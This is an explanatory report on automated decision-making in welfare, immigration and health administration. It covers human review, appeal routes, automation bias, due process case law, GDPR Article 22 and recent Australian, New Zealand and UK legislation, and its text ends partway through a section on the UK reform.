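# Human review of automated decisions in welfare, immigration and medicine: appeal rights and automation bias

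## What automated decisions, human review and appeals are

A decision about a person is automated if software determines its content, whether or not a human signs it. Welfare agencies use software to refuse benefits, immigration departments use it to sort visa applications, and some health insurers use it to deny treatment. People who receive an unfavourable decision often have a legal right to have an official check the software's output or a tribunal hear the case afresh. These forms of review offer quite different levels of protection, and officials, lawyers and engineers use the same terms for them in different senses.

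Official definitions of automation tend to be wide. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for Australian departments that want a bill drafted, applies the term to any use of a computer system to automate part or all of an administrative decision, including software that only matches data or writes a preliminary summary. Much of what this definition covers is more precisely called decision support, which is software that scores, sorts, summarises or recommends but leaves the decision to a human. Data protection law uses a much narrower category, the solely automated decision, which an organisation takes with no meaningful human involvement.

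Whether a system is decision support or makes automated decisions depends partly on what people do with its output. Officials in one office may read the file and decide for themselves, while officials in another use the same program and sign whatever it recommends. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, says in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. The regulator borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement.

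### Three kinds of system

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, gives the example of a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Suppose a statute sets a benefit at £400 a month less half of the claimant's earnings. Someone who earned £300 gets £250, and anyone can check that figure against the statute. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) describes calculators on Portugal's social security portal that use the same legal formula as the administration, so people can work out their entitlement in advance.

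Fixed rules can still produce wrong decisions. The programmers may have mistranslated the statute, so that the error repeats for every claimant in the same position. The Ombudsman warns agencies to plan for this, since a fast system can make a very large number of invalid decisions before anyone notices. A correct formula can also give the wrong result if the input is wrong. If someone types £3,000 instead of £300, the payment in the example falls to zero even though the arithmetic is correct. Frota gives a real case from Serbia, where a welfare registry flagged a donation for a funeral as income.

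A statistical score estimates how likely something is, based on past cases. To score claims for fraud, for example, developers fit a model to old claims with known outcomes to find which features went with fraud, then apply it to new claims. The agency picks a cut-off above which a claim gets extra attention. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs such a model on requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model is meant to pick out requests at higher risk of fraud, according to DWP's *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis of the Universal Credit advances machine learning model*.

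A high score means that the request resembles earlier ones that turned out badly, not that this applicant has lied. Wherever the agency sets the cut-off, some honest people will score above it and some dishonest people below it. Frota says that with prediction "error exists by design". He also distinguishes two kinds of predictive score, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to contest one. Some scores come from a regression formula that a person can read and recompute if the agency discloses it. Others come from machine learning models, whose logic exists only as learned numerical weights, so disclosure alone explains very little.

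The Home Office also uses software to sort visa applications. An earlier "streaming tool" rated each application red, amber or green for high, medium or low risk, according to the immigration law site EIN. The newer Complexity Application Routing Solution sends applications down different routes according to their complexity, and the Home Office maintains that it does not make decisions. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examined that claim in *An inspection of overstayers*, and accepted that the tool helps efficiency but found that the routing affects how much scrutiny an application receives. Software can therefore influence the result of an application even if it does not recommend one.

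Language models, the newest kind, generate text. The Home Office uses one to condense asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary for the official who decides the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists in the pilot read every summary before officials saw it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Such errors are harder to spot than a wrong sum, because a summary can read well and still omit the one sentence on which the claim depends. The pilot version gave no references to the transcript that would have helped a reader find that sentence. The tool went into operation in April 2026, according to a ministerial answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

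Other language models draft the decision itself. Nevada's employment agency planned to have a Google-run tool read the record of an unemployment appeal, check the relevant state law and write a ruling, which the referee who held the hearing would then have to sign. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that in tests on old cases the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director said his staff had fixed these faults. Automation can therefore enter at the appeal stage as well as in the initial decision.

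### Where the humans stand

"A human in the loop" can refer to a person who takes part in an automated decision at any of four points: entering the data, approving the output, reviewing the decision on request, or hearing an appeal.

The most basic of these jobs is entering the data, which claimants often do themselves through an online form. This step influences the decision, and the Ombudsman warns that narrowly worded questions and fields can leave out information the decision needs. For example, a form with a single box for monthly income gives a seasonal worker nowhere to explain that last month was unusual. But entering data is not a check on the software, because the person doing it does not have to see the output.

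The approver sees the output before it takes effect and can accept it or override it with a different decision. The asylum official who receives a summary is in a similar position, though the summary contains no verdict to approve. EDPS regards supervision at this stage as the most consequential because the person can still stop a bad output before it does harm. What approvers know depends on the system's design. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff who handle Universal Credit advances receive a mixture of high-risk requests and requests from a control group. They see no risk rating and are not told that the model sent the requests, so they cannot defer to its score.

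Review on request happens later, and only if the affected person asks for it. This is a serious limit, since it leaves out everyone who did not understand the letter or missed the deadline. But the reviewer hears from the claimant, who may know something that is not in the file. Where legislation provides no review, the Ombudsman tells Australian agencies to offer review by a staff member. Approval and review on request are both forms of human review, in which a person inside the deciding body checks the machine's output. Appeals go to someone outside that body.

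The name on a decision letter is poor evidence that the named person reviewed the case. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel explains that, under Australian drafting practice, a law that lets a computer make decisions has to nominate someone with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or the head of a department. The law then treats the computer's decision as that person's own, even though they may never have seen the file.

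### Internal review, appeal and judicial review

People who want to fight a decision have, broadly, three routes. Details vary between countries and programmes, but the usual pattern is this:

| Route | Who decides | What they may look at | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The body that made the decision | Usually the whole case again, often with new evidence | The same decision or a new one |
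| Appeal | A tribunal or other body independent of the first decision-maker | The merits: facts and law | Its own decision in place of the old one |
| Judicial review | A court | Whether the body acted lawfully | Usually that the body decide again |

In the British benefits system, the first two routes come in sequence. The House of Commons Library's *Challenging benefits decisions* explains that since April 2013, claimants in most cases have had to ask for a "mandatory reconsideration" before they can appeal. The government's guide, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, says that the office that made the decision will look at the whole claim again, and that claimants can send new evidence such as payslips or a specialist's report, but that their benefit may go down or stop as a result. Once they have the outcome, claimants can appeal to the Social Security and Child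 Support Tribunal, which is independent of government and where a judge hears both sides.

Australia offers a clear example of how far a merits appeal reaches. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which formerly heard such appeals, described its task as taking a fresh look at the facts, law and policy and reaching its own decision. Its successor, the Administrative Review Tribunal, can affirm a decision, vary it, set it aside and substitute a new one, or send it back. The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals that end in favour of the person who appealed.

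Judicial review, by contrast, is a challenge to the way a body reached its decision, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, a guide to the procedure in England and Wales. The court will not substitute its own view of the right answer, and the body may be free to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully. Australian law has the same division. According to the Council of Australasian Tribunals' paper *Tribunals as the Generic Face of Justice*, the typical remedy in merits review is to vary or replace the decision, while a court conducting judicial review typically sets it aside and sends it back.

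In the earlier example, the claimant's £300 of earnings went into the system as £3,000. An internal reviewer with the payslip can correct the figure. A tribunal can find as a fact that the claimant earned £300 and award the £250. A court on judicial review would consider whether the agency broke the law in reaching its decision, for instance by ignoring evidence that it had to consider. If the claimant won on that point, the court would normally send the case back to the same agency for another decision. Judicial review suits a complaint that the agency has no power to use the software in this way better than it suits a dispute about one person's wages.

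Here too, the name of a route doesn't reliably show what it offers. An appeal from the tribunal to Britain's Upper Tribunal is possible only if the tribunal made an error of law, so it is much narrower than the tribunal's own hearing. Governments can also replace one route with another. In the foreword to ICIBI's *An inspection of administrative reviews*, the inspector recalls that an internal Home Office process replaced a range of immigration appeal rights a decade earlier, despite objections in Parliament that it was not an adequate substitute.

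### Automation bias

People do all four jobs, and they can stop checking a machine that is generally reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what the machine missed, without enough independent checking. An official who reads the file and agrees with the machine has shown no bias, however often this happens. If the machine is usually right, a careful official will usually agree with it.

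In *Automation*, a report for NASA on computer aids in simulated flight, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two errors. A commission error is following an automated instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine didn't detect it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that imperfect aids lead to both errors.

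Commission and omission errors can both occur in a single asylum file. Suppose a program drafts a refusal on the ground that the applicant gave two different dates for an arrest, but the transcript shows the same date given twice. An official who signs the draft without checking has made a commission error. Suppose the program's summary also leaves out a threat to her family that the applicant mentioned. An official who relies on the summary and never learns of the threat has made an omission error, which is harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts the official to check.

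The Home Office says its officials must read all the evidence before they decide. That is the right rule, but it does not show that officials follow it. In the pilot, evaluators interviewed 11 users of the summary tool, and none felt that it had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that the tool had no influence, because users who missed something that a summary left out would not know to report it.

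### An example agency

The arithmetic later in this report uses an invented agency that refuses 20,000 claims a year on a machine's recommendation. Of those refusals, 2,000 are wrongful, meaning that the claimant was entitled to what they asked for.

A real agency would see 20,000 refusals that looked much alike, and would have to test them to find out how many were mistaken and how many of those mistakes its reviewers caught. The reviewers' detection rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that they correct. Their false-override rate is the share of its right outputs that they wrongly change. Neither rate means much alone, since an official could detect every error by reversing every refusal, or avoid every false override by signing every refusal.

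## Deciding whether a decision may be automated at all

Before an agency tests its reviewers, it has to choose whether software should make the decision at all. American law treats much of that choice as a matter of procedural due process, the state's duty to give people notice, reasons and a fair chance to be heard before or after it takes something from them. The leading welfare case is the US Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

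Before New York City stopped someone's welfare, it sent them a letter giving its reasons, and they could object in writing to a senior official. They got a hearing only after the payments had ended. The Court held that this was too late, because someone who is entitled to welfare may have nothing else to live on while the dispute continues. It required a hearing before payments stopped, where claimants could speak for themselves, bring a lawyer and question witnesses against them. An official who had played no part in the original decision had to base the new one on the rules and the evidence presented, and give reasons for it.

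The Court thought written objections inadequate partly because many claimants could not write effectively. It also pointed out that people who speak to a decision-maker can see which points seem to matter and address them. An online form removes that chance because its designers chose the issues months earlier. If software determines the result, no person hears the claimant.

### Rules written by programmers

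*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Citron, examines how automation can also remove the public's say in making rules. One of its main examples is Colorado's benefits system, where programmers encoded more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. One rule cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before it binds anyone. The Colorado rules affected claimants as much as any regulation would, but they came from programmers' readings of policy, and the public had no chance to object to them.

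Discretion tends to disappear in the same process. Suppose a regulation excuses a missed appointment for "good cause". A caseworker can accept a reason that nobody had thought of, while a program with a fixed list can accept only the reasons on it. Citron recommends that agencies automate firm rules and leave standards such as "good cause" to people. This is sensible, but the distinction is harder to maintain than it sounds, because programmers can turn almost any standard into a rule by picking a list or a threshold, and the result looks like every other rule in the system.

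Coding errors also repeat, sometimes on a large scale. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 526,000 people against whom Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unfounded debts, and Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Ng et al. (2020) argue that public law should therefore address systemic faults as well as protect individuals. Repetition can also help with correction, because an agency that finds a coding error can fix it once and search for every case it affected, which it couldn't do with the private habits of 400 caseworkers. This depends on someone finding the error first and on the agency being willing to look.

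### What a review is worth

Hearings are expensive, and in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Supreme Court declined to require one before the government stopped disability insurance payments. George Eldridge had lost his benefits on the strength of a questionnaire and medical reports, and could get a hearing only afterwards. The Court weighed three factors:

- what the claimant stands to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
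- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the US Supreme Court ruled for the government because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, the evidence was mostly medical and on paper, and claimants who won later got full back pay.

The test is easier to follow with numbers. Take the invented agency introduced earlier, which refuses 20,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them (10%) wrongly. Suppose that a human review before each refusal costs $40 and cuts wrongful refusals to 7%, and that each wrongful refusal costs the claimant $3,000. The expected gain per case is

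(0.10 − 0.07) × $3,000 = $90

which is $50 more than the review costs. Over a year the agency spends $800,000, and 600 people keep $1.8 million that they would otherwise have lost. This leaves wrongful grants aside. If the reviewers also reversed some correct refusals, the agency would have to count that money as well.

The result depends heavily on how many errors the reviewers catch. Here they correct 600 of 2,000, a detection rate of 30%. The gain per case is $300 multiplied by the detection rate, so review pays for itself only if reviewers catch at least 13% of the errors. Reviewers who catch 10% return $30 for every $40 spent. An agency could therefore use its own reviewers' carelessness to justify removing them. Better software also weakens the case for review. If the machine wrongly refused only 4% of the claims, reviewers with the same 30% detection rate would save $36 a case, less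 than the $40 that review costs.

A real agency doesn't know its error rate. In *Mathews*, the two sides cited reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only those that claimants had appealed. If those were error rates, the review in the example would be worth about $30 a case at the lowest rate and more than $500 at the highest.

Citron adds that automation also changes how the costs and benefits of a hearing compare. Paying an expert $50,000 to examine the software makes no sense if only one claimant's $3,000 is at stake. But if the expert finds a coding error that led the agency to wrongly refuse 200 claims of that size, the hearing is worth $600,000. A court that counts only the benefit to the claimant before it will undervalue the hearing.

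Jerry Mashaw, an administrative lawyer, raised a more basic objection within months of the judgment, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). He argued that the Court's three factors deal with accuracy and cost but omit dignity. People care about taking part in decisions about themselves, and losing without a hearing takes away some of their self-respect even if the decision was right. In the worked example, the formula assigns no benefit to reviewing the 18,000 correct refusals, because a review could not properly change the result. On Mashaw's view, those 18,000 people also had an interest in putting their case to someone.

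It is hard to weigh dignity against $40. Mashaw's *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), published two years earlier, had argued that hearings did little to keep a mass welfare programme accurate, and that agencies needed systematic quality control. But his objection does count against one common compromise, in which an official approves the software's output without hearing from the claimant or reading her letter, because this gives her no more of a hearing than the software did.

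### The case for automation

Much of a welfare agency's work involves no dispute. New Zealand pays a Winter Energy Payment to more than 900,000 people and grants it automatically. The country's Ministry of Social Development estimates in its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* that granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. Each would have to process nearly 40 grants a day, which would leave little time for individual judgement. Automatic payment also gets money to people sooner and spares them an appointment that, according to the ministry, some young Māori mothers find stressful and stigmatising.

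Human deciders can also be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed US asylum decisions, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. If the two judges received comparable cases, their error rates must add up to at least 83 percentage points, whatever share of those applicants deserved asylum.

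Those two judges are extremes, and raw grant rates can hide differences between cases. The US Government Accountability Office returned to the question in *Asylum: Variation Exists in Outcomes of Applications Across Immigration Courts and Judges* (2016), using data up to 2014 and a statistical model that held constant factors such as nationality and legal representation. The gaps it estimated were smaller than Miami's but still very large. A typical applicant's chance of success varied by 47 percentage points between judges if she had first applied to the asylum service, and by 57 points if she had claimed asylum as a defence to removal.

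Software would treat identical files the same way, but not necessarily correctly. A model trained on these judges' past decisions would learn something like their average, which would remove the differences between judges without showing which judges had been right. Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues recommended better training for judges and stronger, more independent appellate review.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, takes the argument for machines further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers the main reasons for wanting a human to decide, including accuracy, the chance to participate and be given reasons, and treatment as an individual. He concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision, since human deciders often fail on the same counts. He would usually prefer an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision.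 In statistics, a score is well calibrated if it matches what happens, so about 200 of every 1,000 claims that a model scores at a 20% risk of fraud should turn out to be fraudulent. Huq's use of the term also covers due process, privacy and discrimination.

One reply is that even a perfectly calibrated model can put the other 800 claimants in that group under suspicion, though all of them are honest. Some could clear themselves with a short explanation if they had someone to give it to. Calibration is also hard for an individual to enforce, because she would need the results of thousands of other people's cases to prove that the score was off. In some fields, nobody can measure it. An agency may eventually learn whether a claim was fraudulent, but it rarely learns whether an asylum seeker it refused was telling the truth.

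In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), which is chiefly about criminal justice, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment in the same way. A machine can't stand trial or lose welfare benefits, so their objection would apply however well calibrated it was. The argument seems more persuasive for a prison sentence than for a heating payment.

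Huq's proposal has nonetheless had some influence. Carney lists a right to a well-calibrated decision among the reforms lawyers have discussed since Robodebt. Carney himself concludes that Australia has restored adequate ways for individuals to correct errors but has neglected systemic harm. This gives some support to Huq's emphasis on testing the machine, but it is no reason to give up the individual's right to object. When decisions are frequent and their results can be checked, a tested program plus an easy way to raise unusual facts is probably better than an unaided official. The case for automation is much weaker when the decision depends on whether someone is believable.

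### Whether a computer can exercise discretion

An agency may lack the legal power to automate a decision even when it has good reasons to do so. In Britain, Australia and New Zealand, an official who has a discretionary power must genuinely exercise it. She can follow a policy, but she must remain willing to consider cases that don't fit it, and she can't delegate the power without authority. An agency that replaces her with a program that applies fixed rules risks breaking both requirements, unless legislation permits it.

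The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the even more basic question of whether a computer-generated letter contains a decision at all. A tax official entered details of Mr Pintarich's debt into a system that produced letters from a template. According to the letter, he could clear the debt by paying about $839,000, including interest, by a set date. He paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

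Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that making a decision normally requires both reaching a conclusion through a mental process and expressing it outwardly, and the official had not read the letter before it went out. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies moved to automated systems.

The majority's test let the tax office disown a letter a taxpayer had relied on. It could also hurt people who want to challenge automated refusals. Many statutes give a right of appeal against a "decision", and an agency could argue that there was none if no human went through a mental process. Huggins (2021) describes the fit between automated systems and public law as contested. The Australian drafting practice of treating the computer's output as a named official's decision can ensure that there is a decision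 to appeal against, but the program still can't weigh a fact it has no field for.

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for disabled people. A 2026 bill allows automated decisions within the scheme, with protections and requirements on how the agency automates them, according to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The department's fact sheet, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), gives modest examples such as processing claims and payments, but the bill's wording appears to reach much further. According to a news summary, Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*, the bill expressly permits automation where someone would otherwise exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement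 or form a state of mind. The reference to a state of mind looks like a response to *Pintarich*.

Outside groups objected to both the power to automate decisions and the safeguards. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, criticised "hidden limitations on internal and external review" and the automation of "evaluative administrative actions" in its submission to a Senate committee. It also commented on the chief executive's power to replace the computer's decision with a new one. That power helps a participant only if someone looks at her case and chooses to use it. People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) called for an outright ban on automated decisions in the scheme.

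The government's July amendment was much narrower. It requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This gives participants warning, but it doesn't replace the public comment that Citron wanted, because nobody has to respond to objections. The bill was still changing on 18 August 2026, when the Senate considered further amendments that the department lists in *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026).

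### New Zealand's general power to automate

New Zealand moved faster, passing the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency on 29 May 2026. In *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech complained that there had been no select committee hearings or public submissions. The bill received royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), and its main provisions took effect on 1 July.

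The Act partly gave legal authority to existing practice. In its *Automated Decision-Making Legislative Enabling Framework* (2025), the ministry told the government that it was already automating decisions in 33 processes. It had clear statutory authority only for the treatment of some child support payments. Under the new power, the ministry can approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation", according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). As introduced, the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, published by New Zealand Legislation, extends this to any legislation the ministry administers and to assistance programmes with no basis in legislation.

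For some decisions, the government removed the discretion instead of automating it. The ministry had been using software to decide whether to review people's benefits and whether to suspend payments if they didn't reply, although the statute left both to judgement. The new law makes more of these reviews compulsory at least once every 52 weeks. A compulsory review is much easier to program than a discretionary one, and it gives a claimant less to argue about.

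The ministry's website, in Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026), describes automation as a tool for decisions "where no discretion is required". The Act contains no such limit. Nor does the ministry's Automated Decision-Making Standard, which appears in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). Before the ministry automates a discretionary decision, the Standard requires staff to identify the legal risks, but the official responsible for the process can then simply accept them. The protections therefore vary a good deal in how secure they are:

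| Protection | Where it appears | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a committee, then appeal to an appeal authority and the courts | Social Security Act | Parliament |
| A standard that covers accuracy, bias, transparency, human oversight and three other topics | Social Security Act | Parliament |
| Human reviewers who can correct a challenged decision | The Standard | The ministry, after consultation |
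| No automation where a decision needs discretion | The ministry's website | The ministry |
| No generative AI | The ministry's public statements | The ministry |

CCS Disability Action objects in *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* that the ministry can change the Standard whenever it likes. That is slightly too strong, since the ministry must first consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission, though neither has a veto. The chief executive can also approve exceptions to the Standard. The ministry acknowledges in its disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), that the Privacy Commissioner's office remained concerned about such a general power.

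The review rights are better than these weaknesses might suggest. The Act leaves existing appeals in place, and the Standard requires that human reviewers be able to look beyond the automated part of the decision. A reviewer can therefore consider why someone failed to reply, as well as whether the software recorded this correctly, but only after the payment has stopped.

In New Zealand, for example, the ministry's system now handles reviews of two benefits for people who bring up other people's children, according to a Gazette notice of 1 July 2026. The system continues the payment if a carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if she doesn't respond by the deadline. The ministry gives at least 20 working days' notice where practicable and accepts replies by phone or post. But a carer may not respond because she is ill or the letter went to an old address, and the ministry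 accepts in its impact statement that some disabled people may struggle to respond to similar reviews in time.

Ministers can choose what an automated system does when a claimant doesn't reply. When a claimant's child turned 18 and the claimant didn't answer the ministry's letter, the old system automatically kept the child in the benefit until the end of the year. From September 2026, the new system automatically takes the child out. The ministry expects this change to save about NZ$20.5 million over five years, and describes it as the only policy in the bill that saves money. In a Green Party statement, *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, Menéndez March (2026) called automation a deliberate choice to make help harder to get. His criticism fits the rule on unanswered letters much better than it fits the Winter Energy Payment.

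Scotland has set a different limit. On a web page archived in 2023, Social Security Scotland, the devolved benefits agency, said it used fully automated decisions only when the outcome favoured the claimant. Such a policy keeps most of the speed of automation for straightforward grants and sends possible refusals to a person. It can't help people the system fails to find, and the agency has to pay staff to decide the remaining cases.

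### Questions to answer before automating

The Commonwealth Ombudsman has Australian agencies consider whether an automated system is suitable at all, along with legal authority and discretion. An agency should be able to answer at least these questions in writing before it commissions any software:

1. Does the law leave anything to judgement? If it uses words such as "reasonable" or "good cause", who will deal with the cases that no programmer foresaw?
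2. Which provision authorises the software to determine the result, and will that result count as a decision that people can appeal against?
3. Who has compared the coded rules with the statute, and could people outside the agency comment on them?
4. What might a claimant know that the form has no room for, and can she tell someone before the payment stops?
5. What does the system do if data is missing or nobody replies? Could it make grants automatically and pass every possible refusal to an official?
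6. How many wrongful refusals does the agency expect at full volume, what does each cost the claimant, and what share must reviewers catch to justify their cost?
7. If someone finds a coding error, can the agency identify everyone it affected and reopen their cases, including those who never complained?

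## Working out when the law requires a human

An agency with the legal power to automate a decision may still have to involve a person. In the European Union, this duty comes mainly from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the personal data law that took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

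Nobody has to claim this right for it to apply. The leading judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union. It treats Article 22 as a ban in principle, which an organisation can break even if no one complains. To find out whether the ban covers a particular system, a lawyer works through five questions in order:

1. Does the software produce a decision about a person?
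2. Does that decision have legal or similarly significant effects?
3. Is it solely automated?
4. If so, does an exception permit it?
5. Which safeguards must the organisation then provide?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, Article 22 does not cover the system, but the rest of the GDPR still applies, including the duty to keep personal data accurate.

### When a score counts as a decision

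The judgment is usually known as *SCHUFA*, after a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

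This argument would have left OQ unable to find out how her score was calculated. If SCHUFA made no decision, it didn't owe her the information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender might owe it, but couldn't provide it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court avoided this result by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

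In *SCHUFA*, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved, which was that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Under *SCHUFA*, a score doesn't count as a decision if officials give it little weight. An organisation therefore has to find out what happens to people who score badly.

Suppose officials at the invented agency see all 20,000 refusals the machine recommends before they go out, and change 400. They follow 98% of the recommendations, which looks a lot like "almost all cases". But 18,000 of those refusals are correct, so even officials who made no mistakes would follow 90%. A high rate of agreement suggests that the software largely determines the results, but it doesn't show that the officials are careless. At 98%, though, they can have caught at most 400 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals, or 20%.

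It is less clear how far *SCHUFA* applies within a single organisation. The Court was worried that companies could escape Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another make the decision. When a welfare agency's officials sign what its own software recommends, one organisation does both. The Court's reasoning seems to apply equally well there, since the claimant depends just as much on the score, but the Court didn't have to rule on such a case.

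The test of significant effects is easier to apply in welfare and immigration. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a similarly worded test and lists the refusal of a benefit or visa as a legal effect. The test is harder to apply to software that only selects claims for extra checks. A check that takes an afternoon may hardly matter, but one that delays a payment for five weeks could leave someone unable to pay the rent. The ICO makes a similar point about software that freezes a bank account on suspicion of fraud. If an organisation can't tell in advance whom a decision will significantly affect, the ICO recommends giving everyone the safeguards.

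### The official who only signs

The main weakness of Article 22 is the word "solely", because an organisation can try to avoid the rule by having an official approve the decision. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the qualification as a long-standing concern.

If any human involvement were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, the results would be perverse. Suppose the same program refuses two claimants at different agencies. The first agency sends the refusal straight out, so Article 22 applies and the claimant can demand that a person look at her case. The second has an official click "approve" on 300 refusals a day. Its claimant would lose the right to human intervention because of that click, even though her case got no more consideration than the first claimant's.

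Regulators require human involvement to be meaningful. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that oversight must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took the same position in a consultation it opened in March 2025. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital marketing, its draft added that reviewers must use their authority to overrule the software when a case warrants it.

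In its more detailed draft, the ICO expects the person to review each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations and have the discretion to change the result. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either. The ICO contrasts these cases with a manager who receives an automatic report that an employee has often been late, looks at the data and then decides whether to issue a warning.

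This is a sensible account of what involvement should mean, but outsiders will find it hard to enforce. An official can have the training, the authority and the file on her screen and still sign without reading it, and the claimant can't tell this from the letter. The ICO says organisations should keep a record of how the person was involved. A ticked box marked "reviewed" proves very little, but a record of what she read and how long she took would help.

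When someone brings a case, courts can examine whether a human really reviewed an automated decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim that staff had reviewed its automated decisions to dismiss drivers. It found on the facts that the reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. Uber did not comply with the ruling, and in October the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The drivers had the support of a campaign group, Worker Info Exchange, but few people refused a benefit have similar help.

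### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 permits a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, national or EU law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Public agencies normally rely on legislation, because welfare isn't a contract and someone who needs a benefit to buy food can hardly consent freely. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin.

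Legislation that merely mentions the software isn't enough. It must also protect the people affected. On a literal reading, Article 22 guarantees a minimum set of safeguards only for decisions based on contract or consent and leaves the rest to national law. The CJEU read the exceptions together with the GDPR's preamble and held that authorising laws must contain at least the same three:

- the right to obtain human intervention from the organisation
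- the right to express a point of view
- the right to contest the decision

The Court also expects these laws to require sound statistical methods and steps to reduce errors. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted that Germany's law on credit scoring would meet the requirements, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

Article 22's safeguards supplement a welfare appeal but can't replace one, because they provide only an internal review. Someone who contests a refusal under Article 22 doesn't get a tribunal that can award the benefit. She can complain to a data protection authority, but it will examine how the agency handled her data and is unlikely to decide whether she was too ill to work.

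### The British reform

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Article 22A contains the definitions, 22B the restrictions and 22C the safeguards. Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation.

The main change is that solely automated decisions with significant effects are now generally lawful. An organisation used to need one of the three exceptions, but it can now rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, as long as it provides the safeguards. The ICO gives the example of a lettings platform that scores applicants and automatically rejects some of them. Under the old law, the platform had to show that automation was necessary for a contract, that legislation authorised it or that the applicant had explicitly consented.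 It can now argue that screening applicants serves its legitimate interests and that these outweigh the applicants' interests.

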